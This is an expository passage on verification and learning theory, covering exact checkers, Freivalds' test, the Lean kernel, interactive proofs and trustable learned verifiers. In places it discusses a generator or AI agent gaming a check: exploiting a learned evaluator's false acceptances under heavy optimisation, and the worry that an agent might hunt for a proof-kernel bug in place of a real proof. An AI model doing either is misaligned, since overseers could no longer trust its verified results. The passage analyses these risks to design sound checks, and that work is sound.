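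Part of the reason is that error is measured differently in the two tasks. Suppose 2^50 of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits are valid, and a learned rule accepts 2^70 strings, including all the valid ones. The rule is wrong on about one in a billion random test strings. But if a generator picks at random from the strings the rule accepts, only about one in a million of its outputs is valid. This is an extreme distribution shift, since accepted strings are about a billion times as common among the generator's outputs as among the test strings.

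Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, ask what else a learner would need. In their setting, the learner sees random valid outputs, such as working Python programs, and must build a generator that produces all valid outputs with nearly equal probability. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They give a method that creates its own bad examples:

1. Find a rule that accepts all the examples, even if it accepts far too much.
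2. Generate strings that the rule accepts. Valid strings are rare among them, so the learner can label them all as bad without checking any.
3. Find another rule that accepts the original examples and rejects the bad ones, and keep only the strings that satisfy every rule so far.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

With high probability, each round at least halves the set of accepted strings. In the example above, about 20 halvings would shrink it from 2^70 to 2^50. The method stops somewhat earlier, when valid strings are no longer very rare, and a different learner removes most of the remaining errors.

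The method requires generating strings that satisfy several rules at once. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, without this ability, learning to generate from examples can be infeasible even if the developer can generate and count the strings that any single rule accepts, find a rule that fits any set of labelled examples, and efficiently learn to classify. Their proof assumes that a certain kind of secure signature scheme exists.

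De and colleagues also show that generating from a known rule can be easy when learning to generate from examples is hard, and that the reverse can also be true.

### Generating from a language that nobody can identify

Generating is easier when outputs only need to be valid and new, and don't have to match a distribution. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this task in 2024, calling it language generation in the limit. As Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) describe it in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, an opponent secretly picks a language (an infinite set of strings) from a known collection. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language.

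Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed at generating for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that for many such collections no learner can identify which language the opponent picked.

For example, suppose one language contains all positive whole numbers, and each of the others contains all the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit. The learner can always generate an even number that has not appeared, but it can't reliably identify the language. The opponent reveals numbers from the language with limit 1 until the learner guesses that language, then reveals numbers from the language with limit 3 until the learner guesses that one, and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these languages, it fails for that language. If it eventually guesses each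 one, the opponent can end up revealing every positive whole number while the learner never settles on a guess. A judge that had to be right about every number from some point on would also fail, because its verdicts would identify the language.

For any countable collection, the learner can number the languages and, after t strings, discard any of the first t languages that lack a revealed string. From the rest, it picks the last language that lies inside every remaining language before it, and names one of that language's unrevealed strings. Eventually the learner will have discarded every language listed before the true one that does not contain the whole true language. From then on the true language meets the condition, so the learner picks either the true language or a later one that lies inside it, and every string it names is valid.

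The guarantee also sets no limit on how long the errors continue, and the generator may leave out much of the language, just as the one above never produces an odd number. Panigrahi and colleagues report that a later algorithm covers at least half of the language, by a suitable measure, for every countable collection. They also construct an uncountable collection for which every algorithm can fail to produce even one valid string. The theorem doesn't account for computing time either, and *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) shows that valid strings can be plentiful but hard for an efficient generator to find.

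### Programs that halt

Wentworth's main example involves no learning. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a program that prints one word will do. But no checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on the program's own code, then looped forever if the verdict was "halts" and stopped otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program.

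This proves that no checker can be both sound and complete for all programs, but not that any particular program is hard to judge. One reply to the essay also points out that the comparison is uneven, because the generator has to produce only one program while the checker must judge all of them.

Another reply is that a buyer who wants a program that halts can reject any unclear case and ask again, just as someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. The buyer can accept only programs without loops or recursion, or require a proof of halting that a simple program can check. The exact checker for sorting programs in the first section avoids the problem with a time limit, since running a program for ten seconds shows whether it finishes in that time. These rules reject some good programs, but this matters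 little if the supplier can easily write one that passes.

If generating is trivial, the checker can also run the same generator and see whether the submitted output appears, unless the generator makes random choices. Someone who multiplies two random 500-digit primes knows that the product has exactly two prime factors, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm this from the product alone, and trying every pair of primes would take far too long. The buyer can again ask for more information, in this case the two primes, which make the check easy.

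A dishonest supplier, however, will avoid cases that look doubtful and search for a program that seems clearly fine but isn't, so the checker has to be right about every program anyone might submit. Finding a flaw can be much harder than confirming it once someone has pointed it out.

How much this matters depends on the buyer's test. If the buyer rejects every program with loops or recursion, no program that runs forever can pass, however long the supplier searches. If the buyer relies on a learned evaluator, the supplier can exploit its errors just as a policy does in training. If the evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of bad programs, a careless supplier would get one accepted after about 100 attempts on average. A supplier who can run the evaluator privately could find such a program first and submit only that one.

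## Checks whose guarantee does not depend on the data

A learned evaluator's accuracy is an average over some distribution, so a supplier can search for the outputs on which it is wrong. An exact checker's guarantee covers each output separately. For every bad output x, wherever it came from, the chance e(x) that the checker accepts it is at most some small number s. The false acceptance rate in use is the average of e(x) over the bad outputs that occur. A distribution shift changes only the weights in that average, and since no e(x) exceeds s, the average cannot exceed s either.

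For many exact checkers, s is zero. Others draw random numbers, and s is then the chance that the checker makes an unlucky draw. This chance does not depend on how the output arose.

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Rūsiņš Freivalds described a random check of this kind in the 1970s. Suppose a generator returns a matrix C as the product of two n × n matrices of whole numbers, A and B. The checker draws a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares the outcome with Cr. A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r.

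For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the generator returns 51 in place of 50, the four possible vectors give these results:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
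| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The checker misses this error half the time, and no wrong product is more likely to pass. Let D be C − AB, and suppose its entry in row i and column j is not zero. Row i of D times r is that entry times the jth number in r, plus a sum that does not involve the jth number. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the jth number's two possible values, 0 and 1, makes the total zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 rounds with fresh vectors with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

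Each round takes about 3n² steps. For n = 10,000, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, while multiplying the matrices by the schoolbook method takes a trillion.

Repeating the test works because every round uses a new random draw. Running a learned evaluator 20 times on the same input would mostly repeat the same mistake. But the checker must draw r after the generator has committed to C. If the generator had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, it could put anything in the second column and still pass.

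Even with 20 rounds, a generator that submits a million wrong products has up to a 61% chance of getting at least one accepted. If only one submitted product in a million is correct, up to about half of those that pass are wrong. Another 20 rounds lower both limits to about one in a million. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but with rounded decimals two correct calculations can differ slightly, so the checker needs a tolerance and a more careful analysis.

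### Checking the answer and not the program

A developer who tests a program on sample inputs learns how often it is right on inputs like those. In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking each answer as the program produces it, which they called program checking. The checker may run the program on other inputs too, but it does not look at the code. It has to meet two conditions, each with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes:

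- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer.
- If the program's answer on this input is wrong, the checker rejects it.

A checker may accept or reject a program that is right on the given input but wrong on others. The checker's own work must also take less time than the program's, so it can't repeat the calculation. Freivalds' test meets these conditions for matrix multiplication.

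Blum and Kannan also give a checker for programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose the program answers that networks A and B are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result is the same as A. If the networks are different, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked A. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer matches the choice only half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of a wrong acceptance below one in a million. If the program answers that the networks are the same, the checker uses further calls to the program to match up their points, then confirms the match directly.

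### Certificates and the Lean kernel

Some outputs are easier to check if they come with extra information, called a certificate. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Two divisions confirm that 6 divides both numbers, but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. The equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 is a certificate that there is none, because any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6. A slight extension of Euclid's algorithm finds such an equation for any pair of whole numbers.

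A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, with convenient notation and tactics, which are programs that construct parts of a proof. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how the software translates all this into a proof term, which records the whole argument in a much simpler core language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step in the term follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass.

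Lean's kernel gives the same result for a term whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it. *Trust*, a chapter of an online guide to the kernel, lists what users still have to trust, including Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation, and the compiler, operating system and hardware it relies on. Users also need to know that the formal statement means what they intended. A separate command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, with an extra axiom if the proof has an unfinished step.

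Who wrote a proof does matter for the software around the kernel, because Lean code can perform arbitrary actions on a computer while it compiles. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's manual, therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. It recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator, which compiles the code in isolation and exports the proof as plain data for several independently written kernels to check. The tool also compares the theorem with a trusted file that contains only the statement.

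Using several kernels helps because any one of them can have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes how a false disproof of a famous conjecture passed both the official kernel and an outdated version of an independent one, through two unrelated bugs that developers have since fixed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort, because he knows of no case where one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. De Moura, who created Lean, partly answers this doubt with a later AI-assisted search that found more mistakes in the official kernel, all of which the independent kernel caught.

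Breitner recalls a further worry in *Riemann con leche* (2026), that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unprompted, but AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. In response, Claude wrote con-leche, a kernel, under Breitner's supervision. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler used to build it, so Lean also includes a version in another programming language.

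The official kernel checked con-leche's proof. This is somewhat circular, but a bug in the kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that, for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean proves exactly the same theorems as standard set theory with an added axiom about very large sets.

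### A certified proof and three withdrawn papers

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4 and so on. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, while the statement takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

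The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several kernels, including con-leche, had accepted the exported proof.

Sutherland (2026) logs many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The exported proof is 62 gigabytes. One independent kernel checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it did not support one kind of definition. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. These failures of completeness are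 not evidence against the proof, since a sound checker may decline a valid proof.

Nobody had to follow the argument to reach this verdict. The proof would have been far longer than almost anything in a learned evaluator's training data, but the kernels checked each step by the same rules they would use for a student's exercise. The certification does not explain why the hypothesis is true, and the communities look forward to mathematicians working out the new ideas.

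Most of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October had no such check. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did.

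The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust checked proofs than the withdrawals are. A kernel would reject a proof with a sign error if a later step no longer followed, whereas a human reader has to notice the error, and other papers can build on it until someone does. The withdrawals are weak evidence of how much more reliable the papers with code are, because all three go back to one mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would fall on one without code about 55% of the time. They also don't show how many errors remain in the other papers, because OpenAI could withdraw only papers whose errors someone had found.

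Lean code provides this assurance only after someone has run the checks on it and compared its statement with the paper's. According to Xena's post, for many of the manuscripts nobody had yet done this systematically, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. Running the checks can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and compiling the code required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

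### Questioning an untrusted prover

A written proof must contain everything the checker needs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power can instead question a powerful prover that may be dishonest. The verifier chooses its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

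This lets the verifier check a count that it could never work out alone. The previous section described the problem of counting the ways to place guards so that every corridor has one at an end. For three rooms in a row, 5 of the 8 arrangements work. Let x, y and z be 1 for a room with a guard and 0 for a room without. Then

g = (x + y − xy)(y + z − yz)

is 1 if both corridors are safe and 0 otherwise, so the count is the sum of g over all eight arrangements. The formula also has a value when x, y and z are other numbers, and the verifier uses this:

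1. The prover adds up g over both values of y and of z, and sends the result as a formula in x. The right formula is x + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, as they should.
2. The verifier replaces x with a random number, say 10. The prover must now show that the remaining sum is 12.
3. They do the same for y and then z. The verifier finally calculates g at the three random numbers and compares.

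A prover that claims the count is 6 has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so it passes the first check. But at x = 10 it gives 22 instead of 12, so the prover then has to defend another false claim. The prover avoids this only if the verifier happens to pick a number where the false formula and the true one agree, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one point.

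Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced this method, called the sum-check protocol, around 1990. The calculations use remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. With 100 rooms and 200 corridors there are about 10^30 arrangements, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. If the prime is larger than 2^100, a false count passes with probability below 1 in 10^27. Extensions of the method cover every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

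The honest prover still has to compute the count, which can take impractically long. Much current research is therefore about doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover's work is also feasible.

### Verifying what someone else has learned

In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied interactive proofs to machine learning in a model they called PAC verification. The prover does the learning, and the verifier tries to confirm the result with less data or weaker access to the data.

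If the class contains a perfect rule, the verifier can simply test the prover's rule on fresh labelled examples. Checking is harder when every rule in the class makes mistakes, because a test may show that the prover's rule is wrong 30% of the time but not whether another rule would be wrong only 10% of the time. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) states the two conditions for this case. With an honest prover, the verifier obtains a rule whose error is at most α times that of the best rule in the class, plus ε. A dishonest prover, whatever its computing power, has only a small chance of getting a worse rule accepted.

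Checking a rule can take much less work than learning one. Suppose each rule in the class is a parity, which tests whether an odd number of features in some subset are switched on. With 100 features there are 2^100 parities, and finding the best one from noisy random examples is notoriously hard. In Gur and colleagues' protocol, the verifier estimates how well the best parity does without finding out which one it is. The prover then names a parity, and the verifier tests on random examples whether it does about that well. To make its estimate, the verifier asks the prover to label particular inputs. It mixes in inputs whose labels it already knows, so it is likely to catch a prover that often gives false labels. For a given precision, the number of labelled examples the verifier needs does not depend on the number of features.

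The same is true of rules that use only k of the features, though the number of examples the verifier needs is then proportional to 2^k. Gur and colleagues also have a protocol for a class of shallow circuits that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples alone. In that protocol, the rule the verifier accepts can be worse than the best one by a factor that grows slowly with the number of features.

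These savings matter only if the honest prover is efficient. Gur and colleagues show that if the honest prover has unlimited power, a verifier can handle any class of yes-or-no rules with a fixed number of labelled examples, which makes the problem trivial.

PAC verification also gives no protection against distribution shift, because its soundness guarantee holds for every prover but only on the distribution that the verifier's examples come from. A developer could repeat the verification with a few labelled examples from the deployment distribution, provided the protocol works for that distribution. The three protocols above assume that all inputs are equally likely. Bun and colleagues give a protocol that works under any distribution for rules that accept any input inside one of several separate boxes.

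### Models that prove each answer

A model can also prove its answers one at a time. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that it is right. They tried this with small transformers that compute greatest common divisors, where the proof is an equation like the one for 84 and 30 above. No such equation exists for a wrong answer such as 3, because any sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

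The model's success rate is still an average over a distribution, and it may fall sharply on unfamiliar numbers. But the verifier's soundness applies to every pair of numbers. Under distribution shift, the user may therefore get fewer proven answers, but the verifier still rejects the wrong ones.

### Which tasks are easy to check

All these methods need a task with a suitable check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives five properties that make a task easy to check and therefore easy to train AI on:

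- Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The verdict corresponds as closely as possible to the solution's quality.
- It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem by quality.

Sudoku puzzles take far longer to solve than to check, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Writing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance can make checking easier, and so can a new method. For example, Freivalds' test checks a matrix product in less time than it takes to repeat the multiplication.

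Wei's fourth property is weaker than soundness. The evaluator described earlier overrated one output in a thousand and scored the rest accurately, but heavy selection on its scores still picked worthless outputs. A task can therefore have all five properties on ordinary outputs and still be unsafe to optimise against.

With a sound check, a developer can optimise as hard as the budget allows. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests many candidate solutions to one problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. The search method need not work on other problems, because the check applies directly to the arrangement it found.

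Other tasks have no quick check. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and it takes years to find out whether a new diet benefits most people. A learned evaluator could score the diet in seconds, but the score would only be a prediction based on its training data.

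## Training a verifier that stays reliable on new kinds of solution

An exact checker needs a written rule, and nobody has written one that covers arguments in ordinary language. Balcan and colleagues, whose definition of a verifier appears in the first section, ask how much of an exact checker's guarantee a verifier trained on examples can provide. Their verifier checks solutions made of steps, such as a mathematical argument or a travel plan, and identifies the first faulty step in any solution it rejects.

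### Being right on average and rejecting every fault

A "simple" verifier correctly judges most solutions from one distribution. The number of labelled solutions needed to train it grows with log|H|, where H is the class of candidate verifiers (the first section gives the formula). A generator that retries after each rejection can move away from the training distribution, and the verifier's accuracy is then no longer guaranteed.

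For most problems, a trustable verifier must reject every faulty solution, however unusual, and still accept all or a large share of the correct ones. If it does this on 95% of problems, a generator can make a million attempts at one of those problems without getting a faulty solution accepted. On the other 5%, the verifier may accept faulty solutions.

### Learning from all the reference solutions

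Trustable verifiers can need surprisingly few examples when the set of possible steps is finite, each problem has only a few correct solutions, and the developer can supply all of them. The learner creates its own bad examples by following each of these reference solutions and, at every point, marking as faulty each step that no reference solution takes. If a problem has one reference solution of 10 steps, and there are 1,000 possible steps, the learner gets 10 good examples and 9,990 bad ones without anyone labeling a faulty solution.

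These examples are enough to expose any mistake that a candidate verifier makes on the problem. If the candidate accepts a faulty solution, it must have accepted the first step where that solution departs from the reference solutions, and that step is among the bad examples. The rest of the proof and the formula are the same as for simple verifiers. With a million candidates, a failure rate of 5% and 99% confidence, the learner needs 369 problems with their reference solutions.

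The verifier treats any solution outside the reference set as faulty, even a valid one that uses a new method. This may be acceptable if the reference solutions come from a program that always follows the same procedure, but it is a serious limitation for mathematical arguments, which people can usually write in many ways.

### Learning from one correct solution per problem

When a problem has many correct solutions, the developer may be able to supply only one, chosen at random. The learner then has no examples of incorrect steps, because a step missing from one correct solution may appear in another. For this case, Balcan and colleagues' method keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the training solutions, and accepts a new solution only if all of those verifiers accept it.

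Suppose three candidate verifiers judge how students solve equations. All three allow adding the same number to both sides. Verifier A also allows multiplying both sides by a nonzero number. Verifier B allows everything A does, plus dividing both sides by x. Verifier C also allows squaring both sides, but not multiplying them.

At first, the method accepts only solutions that use addition alone, because the three candidates agree only on those. Then a training solution multiplies both sides by 3, which rules out C. The remaining candidates, A and B, agree on solutions that use addition and multiplication.

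If A is the right verifier, because dividing by x can lose the solution x = 0, the method now makes no mistakes. Correct solutions can't rule out B, because B accepts everything that A accepts, so a learner that picked any candidate that fits the data might pick B and keep accepting faulty solutions however many examples it saw. If B is the right verifier, perhaps because every problem states that x is positive, the method wrongly rejects solutions that divide by x until one appears in the training data and rules out A.

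The right verifier accepts every training solution, so it is always among the candidates that have to agree. The method therefore never accepts a faulty solution, provided that the right verifier was in the class to begin with. Its mistakes are all false rejections, and making those rare can take an enormous number of examples. To accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct solutions on all but a share ε of problems, it needs at most

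(|H| log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (ηε)

examples, which grows with |H| itself instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates, η at 10%, ε at 5% and 99% confidence, that is about 139 million examples.

For some classes, no method can avoid this growth. Suppose a single problem has possible solutions that fall into 1,000 equal groups, and all the solutions are correct except those in one unknown group. Each candidate verifier rejects a different group. After 250 examples, the learner knows of at most 250 safe groups. To accept half of the correct solutions, it has to accept some from about 250 of the other 750 groups. The faulty group is equally likely to be any of those 750, so the chance of accepting a faulty solution is about one in three.

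The same task would be trivial for a simple verifier, because if test solutions came evenly from all the groups, accepting everything would give an error rate of 0.1%. The extra examples are needed to reject that 0.1%, which a generator might produce after repeated attempts.

The learner needs far fewer examples if the class of verifiers is closed under intersection, which means that for any two verifiers in the class, the class also contains the verifier that accepts only what both accept. Suppose there are 20 kinds of step, and the class contains a verifier for each of the roughly one million possible sets of allowed steps. The learner then only has to collect the kinds of step that occur in correct solutions, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of kinds of step, not the number of verifiers. Balcan and colleagues show that puzzles with hidden rules about which moves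 are legal, such as ferrying a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river, also have this structure.

### New solutions to familiar kinds of problem

A trustable verifier stays reliable when the solutions change but not, in general, when the problems do. For example, a verifier learned from all the reference solutions may fail on 5% of problems from the training distribution. If that 5% consists of all the geometry problems, the verifier gives no protection to someone who asks only about geometry.

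The method that accepts a solution only if all remaining candidate verifiers accept it is a partial exception. The proof that it never accepts a faulty solution does not depend on the distribution of problems, so it also holds for new kinds of problem. But on those problems the method may reject every correct solution, because the training data have not ruled out the candidate verifiers that reject them.

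This protection requires that the class contain the right verifier and that every training solution be correct. A single faulty training solution would rule out the right verifier, and the remaining candidates might then agree on a wrong verdict. If no candidate is perfect, a developer who has all the reference solutions can still find one whose failure rate is within ε of the best candidate's, though the best candidate may itself fail often. In the example with a million candidates, this takes about 15,300 problems instead of 369.

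### When learning to verify means learning to generate

If each problem has exactly one reference solution and the number of options at each step is small, learning to verify is equivalent to learning to generate. The verifier here must reject a solution at the first step that departs from the reference. Someone with such a verifier can find the reference solution by trying each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then doing the same for each later step. With 10 steps and 1,000 options for each, this takes at most 10,000 verdicts, although there are 10^30 possible solutions. Conversely, someone with a generator that produces the reference solution can verify any other solution by comparing the two.

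This verifier rejects invalid steps and also valid steps that lead away from the reference solution, so it needs information about how the solution should continue. The previous sections described a similar speed-up, in which a checker immediately rejected each wrong bit of an unfinished string.

The equivalence fails if the verifier judges only finished solutions. Suppose each problem is a logical formula that exactly one assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies. Checking a complete assignment is quick, but under a standard assumption no efficient program can find the right one for every such formula. The equivalence also fails if there are too many possible steps to try. With 100 variables, a solution that sets them all in one step has 2^100 options for that step. There are also too many possible sentences to try, so the equivalence has little practical use when steps are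 written in ordinary language.

### Solutions that arrive in any order

The verifiers described so far learn from a fixed set of examples. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies one that keeps learning while in use. Problems and solutions arrive in any order, and an adversary may choose them. After each verdict, an expert tells the learner where the first faulty step was, if there was one. The aim is to limit the number of mistakes over the whole sequence, so the guarantee does not depend on a training distribution.

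If all mistakes count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the candidate verifiers that have been right so far. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so with a million candidates the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. If it must never accept a faulty solution, it has to reject any solution that at least one remaining candidate rejects. Each mistake may then rule out only one candidate, so the learner can make up to 999,999 mistakes.

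Allowing a few false acceptances greatly reduces the total number of mistakes. The table uses a formula from the paper to give an upper limit on the mistakes the best learner makes, for any class of a million candidates.

| False acceptances allowed | Limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

For some classes, a learner can do much better than these limits. If each candidate rejects exactly one solution and no two reject the same one, a learner that is allowed one false acceptance can accept everything until it makes that mistake. The mistake reveals the faulty solution, so the learner never makes another. For the river-crossing puzzles, the cautious learner's limit is as low as the majority learner's, so forbidding false acceptances does not raise the limit on mistakes.

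For other classes, limiting false acceptances leads to even more false rejections. In one infinite class, the right verifier depends on an unknown direction in a space with d dimensions. When d is 10, a learner allowed nine false acceptances makes at most nine mistakes in total. If it is allowed only eight, an adversary can force it to make false rejections forever.

The best learner chooses between the two possible verdicts by comparing how many more mistakes it could be forced to make if each turned out to be wrong, taking into account that a false acceptance uses up part of its allowance. Once the allowance is gone, it rejects anything that a remaining candidate rejects, as in the three-verifier example. Calculating these numbers exactly would be infeasible for a large neural network, so the result describes the best possible trade-off more than a practical training method.

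### Turning a weak generator into a cautious one

A verifier that judges single steps can make a weak generator much stronger. Suppose the generator has a 20% chance of producing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. It solves a 10-step problem about once in 10 million attempts. With a perfect verifier that checks each step before the generator moves on, it needs about five tries per step, or 50 in all. If it can try each step up to 35 times, it solves the problem more than 99% of the time.

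Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned verifier can provide much of this benefit. During training, the generator proposes steps, the verifier decides which to keep, and an expert corrects the verifier's first mistake on each problem. This produces a series of verifiers, and the developer chooses one by testing them on fresh problems. Together, the generator and the chosen verifier either give a solution or reply "I don't know".

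The limits on the two kinds of mistake determine how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the learner makes at most 1 false acceptance and 19 false rejections, and the developer sets the verifier's total error rate at 10%. Since false acceptances are a twentieth of the limit, the system gives a wrong solution on at most 0.5% of problems. If the generator has its 20% chance per step on 90% of problems, the system replies "I don't know" on at most about 21% of them. If the learner never makes false acceptances, the system never gives a wrong solution, but it may need far more training to avoid replying "I don't know" most of the time.

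The same proof covers a group of generators, as long as at least one of them has a reasonable chance of producing the next step at each point. One might be good at calculus and another at geometry, so the group could solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. The generators may also change what they propose in response to the verifier's verdicts. This kind of shift voids a simple verifier's guarantee, but the guarantee holds here because the verifier trains on the solutions that its own verdicts lead to. The problems must still come from one fixed distribution.

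Training a verifier on records of a generator working with a perfect verifier can give worse results than training it on its own interactions with the generator. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves normally until a verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and then often proposes one particular faulty step. A perfect verifier never makes that mistake, so the records almost never contain the faulty step. An imperfect learned verifier does make it, and then receives an input that its training data did not prepare it for. In this example, a verifier trained on m records must either reject a substantial share of correct steps or have a false acceptance rate on the order of d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the verifier class. Training on the verifier's own interactions lowers that rate to roughly 1/m. If d is 100 and m is 10,000, the rates are 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants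 and logarithms.

Having an expert label every step is expensive. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer has them all, a program can replace the expert by checking whether the steps so far match the beginning of one of them. Under the same condition, a trustable verifier needs only about log|H| examples.

### Facts that a model can verify but not state

Neither paper reports experiments, but others have measured parts of what the theory describes. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested whether language models learn to verify a fact before they can state it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They then trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. At each stage, they asked the models to state the fact, to confirm the right answer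 and to reject a wrong one. The training data contained no such questions.

All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. More training closed this gap for most models, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. A developer could not have detected the gap from the training loss, which fell steadily throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

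This agrees with the earlier result that recognising good outputs can take less data than producing them. It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce the name of an invented cure.

The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models on sentences with the new ones. The models switched to stating the new answers but still confirmed the old ones. Davidson and colleagues point out that no training sentence said the old answer was wrong. Similarly, correct solutions alone could never rule out verifier B in the example above. The change in answers is a concept shift that the model learns as a generator but not as a verifier, so its false acceptance rate rises.

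Larger commercial models show similar patterns on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model checks each claim separately, it accepts only the correct claim about 70% of the time and only the wrong claim about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases, it accepts both or neither.

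If these rates also held for the model's own answers, filtering those answers would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. The rates probably would not hold, because the researchers made up the wrong scores used in the test, and a model may find its own errors harder to spot. Davidson and colleagues did not test such filtering.

The models also had trouble with facts that change every week. When asked whether a song held a certain position in the American music charts, they were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. More reasoning did not close the gap between stating facts and verifying them. The gap was larger in smaller versions of the same models, which lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. This is a reason to measure a small model's false acceptance rate separately when using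 it as a verifier.

### Learned checks on another model's outputs

A developer can also use examples to write a program that checks outputs. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) have a language model write a small set of Python functions that each test one property of an output. They run the functions on labelled outputs and show the model examples of false acceptances and false rejections. The model then adds, removes or rewrites functions. After 20 rounds, they keep the set whose verdicts best match the labels. In their experiments, this set had between one and six functions.

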